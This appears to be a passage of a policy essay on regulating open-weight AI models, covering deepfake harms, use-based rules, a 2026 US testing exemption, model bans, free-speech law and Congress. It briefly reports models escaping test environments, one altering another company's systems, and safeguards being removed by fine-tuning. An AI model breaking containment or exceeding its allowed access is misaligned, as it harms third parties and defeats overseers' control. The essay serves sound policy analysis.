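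Payment firms acted faster than most legislatures could, but their influence depends on a site needing their services. They also don't owe users the reasons or the right of appeal that people might expect from a public authority. A law on hosts could require reasons and a right of appeal, and could apply to sites that don't take card payments. It would need to cover copies under new names, because most of the displaced models were easy to upload again.

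### App operators

Many people who can't run an image model use a website that does it for them. Some of these sites charge as little as 6 cents per image, according to research that Cui and colleagues cite. In September 2023, 34 such services together had over 24 million visitors. Their operators are deployers and, like other businesses with paying customers, are easier to find than most modifiers.

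From 2 December 2026, the EU will ban non-consensual AI-generated intimate images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review reports that the bans are part of amendments that entered into force in July. Regulators will not have to establish who altered the model behind an app before acting against its operator. They may still struggle with a small company outside the EU that can reopen under another name. The bans have not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence of how well they work.

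Such a rule shouldn't be limited to altered models, because people can also misuse a large closed service. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people on a large scale. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Kamachee and colleagues cite a researcher's figure of 7,751 an hour at the peak. The first estimate averages about 11,000 an hour, which is higher than that peak, so the two must differ in method or definition.

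Nobody had to retrain Grok to produce these images, so the case counts against the strong version of the objection to release-time rules, even though altered models play a large part in this kind of harm. As with Fable 5, the operator could restrict the feature for everyone at once. NBC News reported in January that X, the social network where people were using Grok, limited some of the images but that Grok would still make them. Another NBC report, listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), says Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

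Rules on operators do nothing about a person who runs a model at home. Using detection software, Cui and colleagues attributed about 42 percent of the fully synthetic images on 4chan to the Stable Diffusion family. Some of those images may have come from apps built on the same models, so the share that home users made is unknown.

### Users and platforms

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The UK's Online Safety Act similarly prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues report that critics faulted the Act for not covering the creation of deepfakes, and that the government has since announced that it intends to criminalise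 that too.

These laws apply whether the image came from an altered copy of Stable Diffusion, an unmodified closed model or ordinary editing software. Prosecutors have to show what a person published, but they don't have to show how that person trained a model. This is the main attraction of a use-based rule, and cheap modification doesn't weaken it.

The removal duty depends on someone reporting the image. Cui and colleagues found images of one celebrity in 38 4chan threads, but images of ordinary people rarely left the thread where they first appeared. If a classmate requests a deepfake of a student there, the student may never find out and so never ask for its removal. Some exchanges also move to private groups, where victims are even less likely to find them.

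Cui and colleagues collected their data about nine months after the Act became law but before the removal duty took effect for platforms, so the data can't show whether that duty works. The 24,105 items do show that the threat of prosecution had not ended the practice on that board, though its users are anonymous and many may live outside the United States.

### The case for rules on use

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the general argument for rules on use. They say that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message asking someone to open a link, with only the linked page being malicious. To avoid helping with phishing, a model would have to refuse to write a great many normal emails.

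They conclude that defences belong mainly where people use a model's output to do harm. For example, email scanners can block phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because an investigator can judge an account with hundreds of requests more reliably than a model can judge one request. This requirement fits apps and closed services well, but a site that only offers weights for download can monitor only uploads.

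Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse images are harmful whoever makes them and for whatever purpose, so it makes sense for a model to refuse to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor first put non-consensual images of adults in the same category, then corrected themselves, because a model can't determine whether the person depicted consented. It could prevent such images only by refusing to generate any nudity. They consider that a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, since people would lose much less from it than from a model that refused to write emails.

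Deepfakes support much of this argument. The same file can be used for satire or abuse, and no test of the weights could show whether the person depicted consented. But the history of Stable Diffusion suggests that a developer's choices can make abuse harder, even when the developer doesn't know the context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some measures belong at the model level and others in the system or setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that open models add substantially to the risk of non-consensual intimate images, which is a reason to regulate the models' release as well as their use.

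### Frequent harms and rare attacks

Critics of relying on use-based rules accept that such rules can work for common harms that investigators can trace. But they object that punishment afterwards does little about a rare attack that kills thousands of people. An attacker who expects to die will not fear prison, and no individual could pay for the damage.

Frequency matters because catching someone who offends repeatedly prevents later offences. The most productive maker in the 4chan study posted 780 items. Stopping that person after the first 100 would have prevented the other 680, or 87 percent. If someone uses a model to carry out a single biological attack, an arrest the next day prevents none of the deaths. Legislators can also learn from thousands of deepfake cases and revise a law that isn't working, but they can't wait for several mass-casualty attacks before revising a law meant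 to prevent them.

Deepfakes meet the first condition much better than the second. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15 percent of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. But on 4chan the makers are anonymous, and many victims don't know the images exist. Although this harm is common, nobody has shown that punishing users has reduced it overall. The clearest changes so far came from Stability AI's decision to filter its data and payment firms' pressure on Civitai, but people partly avoided both by using older or archived models.

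The objection is strongest against relying on punishment alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also want barriers that work before an attack. They point out that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. Screening DNA orders is one barrier to getting the materials.

Their claim that AI adds little to what attackers can find online has less support than it did in 2024, given the altered gpt-oss's later results on tests of practical biological know-how. Answering test questions is still very different from making a weapon, but each step that a model helps with makes prevention depend more on the remaining barriers. If one supplier fails to screen an order, legal punishment after an attack is no substitute for having withheld a dangerous model.

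Testing before release is therefore more valuable for rare, severe harms than for deepfakes, where the models' abilities are already well known. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests should mainly warn defenders about new abilities, and that outsiders should run them because developers have little incentive to look for dangers they can't fix. To warn defenders, the tests have to include open-weight models, since attackers can choose those as easily as closed ones.

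## The 2026 exemption of open-weight models from US testing

In August 2026, according to press reports, the White House told AI companies that its new pre-release testing programme would exclude open-weight models. The administration gave no public reason. Outside the government, the philosopher and technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy addressed the claim that testing such models is pointless because anyone can alter them after release.

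### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump created the programme with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

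The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

The order doesn't mention open weights. Its threshold depends on measured ability, so in principle it could apply to a modified model trained with very little compute. But the benchmark concerns hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under the order.

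### The July letter and Amodei's proposal

On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it had replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known programming leaderboard. US officials were already considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and American companies began to organise against such restrictions. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter citing a survey that found nearly half of founders used open-weight models in their products (Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*).

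Larger companies followed two days later with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release, and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect.

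The letter does not rule out testing before release, but it asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". By the time anyone demonstrates harm from an open-weight model, the developer can no longer withhold it.

Dario Amodei did not sign. In his post for Anthropic on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for risks in hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted to use the test results to decide whether open weights add to the risk, and thought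 the Chinese government would have to take part for the tests to be effective.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Anthropic does have a commercial interest. A test costs a developer about the same whether it sells its model or gives it away, so the expense is harder on a company that earns little from the model. That is a reason to keep the test affordable, but the test is no less informative because of it.

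### The reported exemption

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but didn't disclose the document, the measurements or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials discussed the framework with AI companies the next day, and reporters learned of the exemption from people familiar with the policy.

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the programme would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models were exempt too, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported that the exclusion applied "at least for now" and that the White House had not answered a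 request for comment. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Reporters and critics have suggested possible reasons for the exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. MacCarthy thinks a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association played a part. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that week that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. He was speaking about regulation in general, so his remarks don't establish why the White House exempted open models. None of these explanations depends on how cheaply people can modify a model.

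Lower capability is a poor reason for exempting the whole category. The NSA's threshold would exclude weak open models anyway, so the exemption affects only open models strong enough to cross it. An open model might cross it soon. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Kimi K3 scored three points below the best closed American model on a general index of ability. AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking. If the best closed model only just reached a fixed threshold in August 2026, an open model with that lag would reach it between December 2026 and March 2027.

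A developer could also avoid the test by publishing the weights. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Ramkumar's sources thought the programme might not apply to Meta, so this case may be hypothetical. The programme is formally voluntary for the companies it does cover, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky. Publishing the weights would remove that pressure, even though the developer would lose control of the model once it was released.

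### MacCarthy on ordinary use

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the objection much as its supporters would. MacCarthy adds an example from the nonprofit CivAI, whose research director asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct.

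His best reply is that ordinary use of an open model also carries risks. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. During a test of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, the model reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began selling access. Accidents like these don't require a criminal or a modified model, so the share of harm from altered copies, *s*, is probably much lower for accidents than for deliberate attacks.

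Open-weight models are also widely used for ordinary purposes. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report on Chinese open-weight models by congressional committees. In August, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could greatly understate total use, because companies also run these models on their own machines. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Few small businesses are likely to take such precautions on their own, and published test results would help small businesses choose a model.

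Some models also help with crime without being modified. CNAS (2026) describes US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Testing the original DeepSeek model would have given regulators a fairly accurate picture of the help a scammer could get from it.

This reply justifies testing open models, but it doesn't show that the current US programme is the right test for them. A benchmark of hacking ability may not reveal whether an agent will leave its assigned environment, so officials would have to measure that tendency separately.

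### Can closed models lose their safeguards too?

MacCarthy also replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning can do this, though the developer can still withdraw the altered model. Distillation leaves the closed model and its safeguards unchanged, but it creates a different serious problem by giving someone else a new model with some of the same abilities.

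At most, this reply shows that removable safeguards can be worth having. Their value depends on what they cost and how many people leave them in place.

MacCarthy's answer would be stronger if he asked the government to test models after removing their refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The objection that criminals will use a different model would then be much weaker.

### Banning a model that fails

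MacCarthy argues that a mandatory test is ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He says that governments banned guns anyway and that public safety greatly improved.

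Guns are a poor comparison because they are physical objects. Each new illegal owner needs another gun, which the police can confiscate, whereas one surviving copy of a model can supply everybody. MacCarthy's other examples, copyright infringement and child pornography, are closer because they involve digital files. Bans on these serve a purpose even though some people break them.

How much a ban achieves depends on whom it stops. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people would misuse a model and a ban stops the 900 least determined. If all 1,000 would have done the same amount of harm, the ban prevents 90 percent of it. But if the harm is a major attack, and each of the 100 most determined people is 100 times as likely to carry one out as each of the others, the ban reduces the expected number of attacks by only 900/(900 + 100 × 100), or about 8 percent. MacCarthy's comparison is therefore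 more persuasive for scams and deepfakes than for biological weapons, which are the main reason for banning a model.

His argument about the companies that store and run models is stronger. He says that criminals would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all within reach of US law. This is overstated, since people can exchange files directly and run small models at home. But Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights as DeepSeek's V3, and few individuals own a machine that could run it. An order to cloud companies could therefore prevent a good deal of misuse of the largest models, at least until someone trained a smaller model on their answers.

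The order would also have to cover derivatives. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American startup had improved or a version hosted in Europe. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If K2.5 had failed a test, a ban that ignored derivatives would have left Anysphere's version on sale, while a ban on every derivative might have removed a harmless product. Legislators could ban each derivative of a failed model unless its modifier shows that it passes the same test. Hosts could apply this rule to models with a declared origin, but they would need detection software to find undeclared derivatives.

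### Chinese developers and foreign hosts

MacCarthy accepts that US law is hard to enforce against foreign hosts, so he proposes cooperating with China. He cites joint police work against child pornography networks and online scam centres as a precedent. He would also make access to the US market conditional on safety testing for both closed and open models.

The US government could test an American open-weight model before release, while the developer still had the only copy. It can't do that with a Chinese model unless the developer cooperates. If American officials first see the weights on the day of publication, they can respond to a failed test with warnings and orders to American hosts, but they can't keep the model private.

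Market access would give Washington some leverage over Chinese developers, because they also sell access to their models, often for far less than American companies charge. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A developer that mainly wants its free weights to be widely used has less to lose, since people abroad could still download them.

The Chinese government could control publication itself, and in October it moved closer to doing so by proposing restrictions on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The technical criteria for models include training compute of 10^26 FLOP, a size of two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold. DeepSeek's V3 is far below the size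 and compute thresholds, so only its ranking could have brought it within the rules.

Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the public consultation ran until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the requirement covers licensing Chinese technology abroad, but it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. An open licence available to anyone might count.

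*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Thorbecke thinks Beijing isn't closing off the supply for now but has made clear that it can. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) had already described an emerging Chinese policy under which developers could freely release basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in the country.

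If China adopts that policy, it will review its strongest open models before release while the United States exempts its own. But the reviews might not cover the dangers that worry other countries, and CNAS warns that an open model that passes a badly designed test still spreads worldwide. Cooperation would be more useful if the two governments agreed on what to test, including how to modify the model before testing it.

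### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, supports both open weights and regulation. In his blog essay *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), he argues that each duty should fall on whoever controls the relevant decision. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosts for showing where a model came from and checking its files, product builders for what a system may access and do, and users for deliberate misuse.

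Buytaert illustrates this with Drupal. The project isn't responsible if someone uses its code to run a fraudulent website, but it is responsible for how it handles security flaws. A similar division makes sense for models. Whoever removes a model's refusals controls that choice, but the original developer makes it possible by publishing the weights. On Buytaert's own principle, a developer that publishes weights should at least test for changes it can easily foresee.

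Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that publication would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable. Let *h* be the expected harm that publication would add to what people can already do, and let *q* be the share of that harm that would occur anyway because people would obtain a similar model elsewhere. Then:

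harm prevented by blocking the release = *h*(1 − *q*)

His test requires *h* to be very large and *q* well below 1, so it would rarely stop an American company from releasing a model that a Chinese competitor had already matched. That seems right for any single decision, but small increases in *h* can add up across decisions, as with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss to existing models. The value of *q* also depends on the period considered, because blocking a release prevents little harm once a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model.

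Buytaert had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model had crossed his line, but he thought one eventually would. A government can't collect the evidence he demands without testing altered versions before release. If it exempts open-weight models from testing, it will usually have to rely on the developer's own results, and many developers publish none.

### Are model weights speech?

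A US law that required a licence to publish weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Lawyers call a requirement to get government permission before speaking a "prior restraint", and American courts view such restraints with great suspicion.

Lawyers disagree about whether publishing weights is speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare claims that language models are "pure speech", but concedes that this is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First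 Amendment Problem* argues that weights may have some constitutional protection, but that this wouldn't invalidate every safety law.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but recommends that legislators build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. In other fields, courts have looked for clear criteria, short deadlines and quick judicial review. These safeguards would be sensible even if weights are not speech, because an agency that could delay a release indefinitely could in effect ban it without giving a reason.

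Developers could also cite cheap modification in court. If judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard, the government would have to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. A developer could reply that blocking its model achieved nothing because people could alter another one just as easily. The government would then need evidence that the developer's model, once altered, was more dangerous than those already available.

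A duty to test a model and report the results would be easier to defend than a licence, because it wouldn't give an official the power to stop the developer from publishing. Some developers might still object that the law forced them to speak.

### Congress and the testing agency in late 2026

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements. The strictest tier would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by amuse on X. Licensed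 private organisations would judge whether those companies' safety plans were adequate. The government could also impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophic risk were imminent.

These tiers depend on a company's size, not on whether it publishes weights, so the bill would avoid the incentive the White House exemption creates. But a developer that trained a strong model cheaply could stay below the highest tier, and hardly anyone who modifies a model would reach it. Representative Josh Gottheimer has instead proposed mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

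The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). This could effectively ban publishing the weights of any covered model, unless legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, as in SB 1047.

In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would let states keep stricter laws, and it would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business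 leaders, has asked Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The congressional report on Chinese models recommended building up America's open-weight industry.

The White House still relies on voluntary commitments. Companies that signed a September agreement with Trump promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they have complied (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

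Any mandatory test would also need a capable agency. CAISI, the federal testing centre, was recently renamed CAISSI. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* reported in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The lack of publication is a particular problem for open-weight models because, once weights are public, the hosts, businesses and defenders who can still reduce the danger need to see the results.
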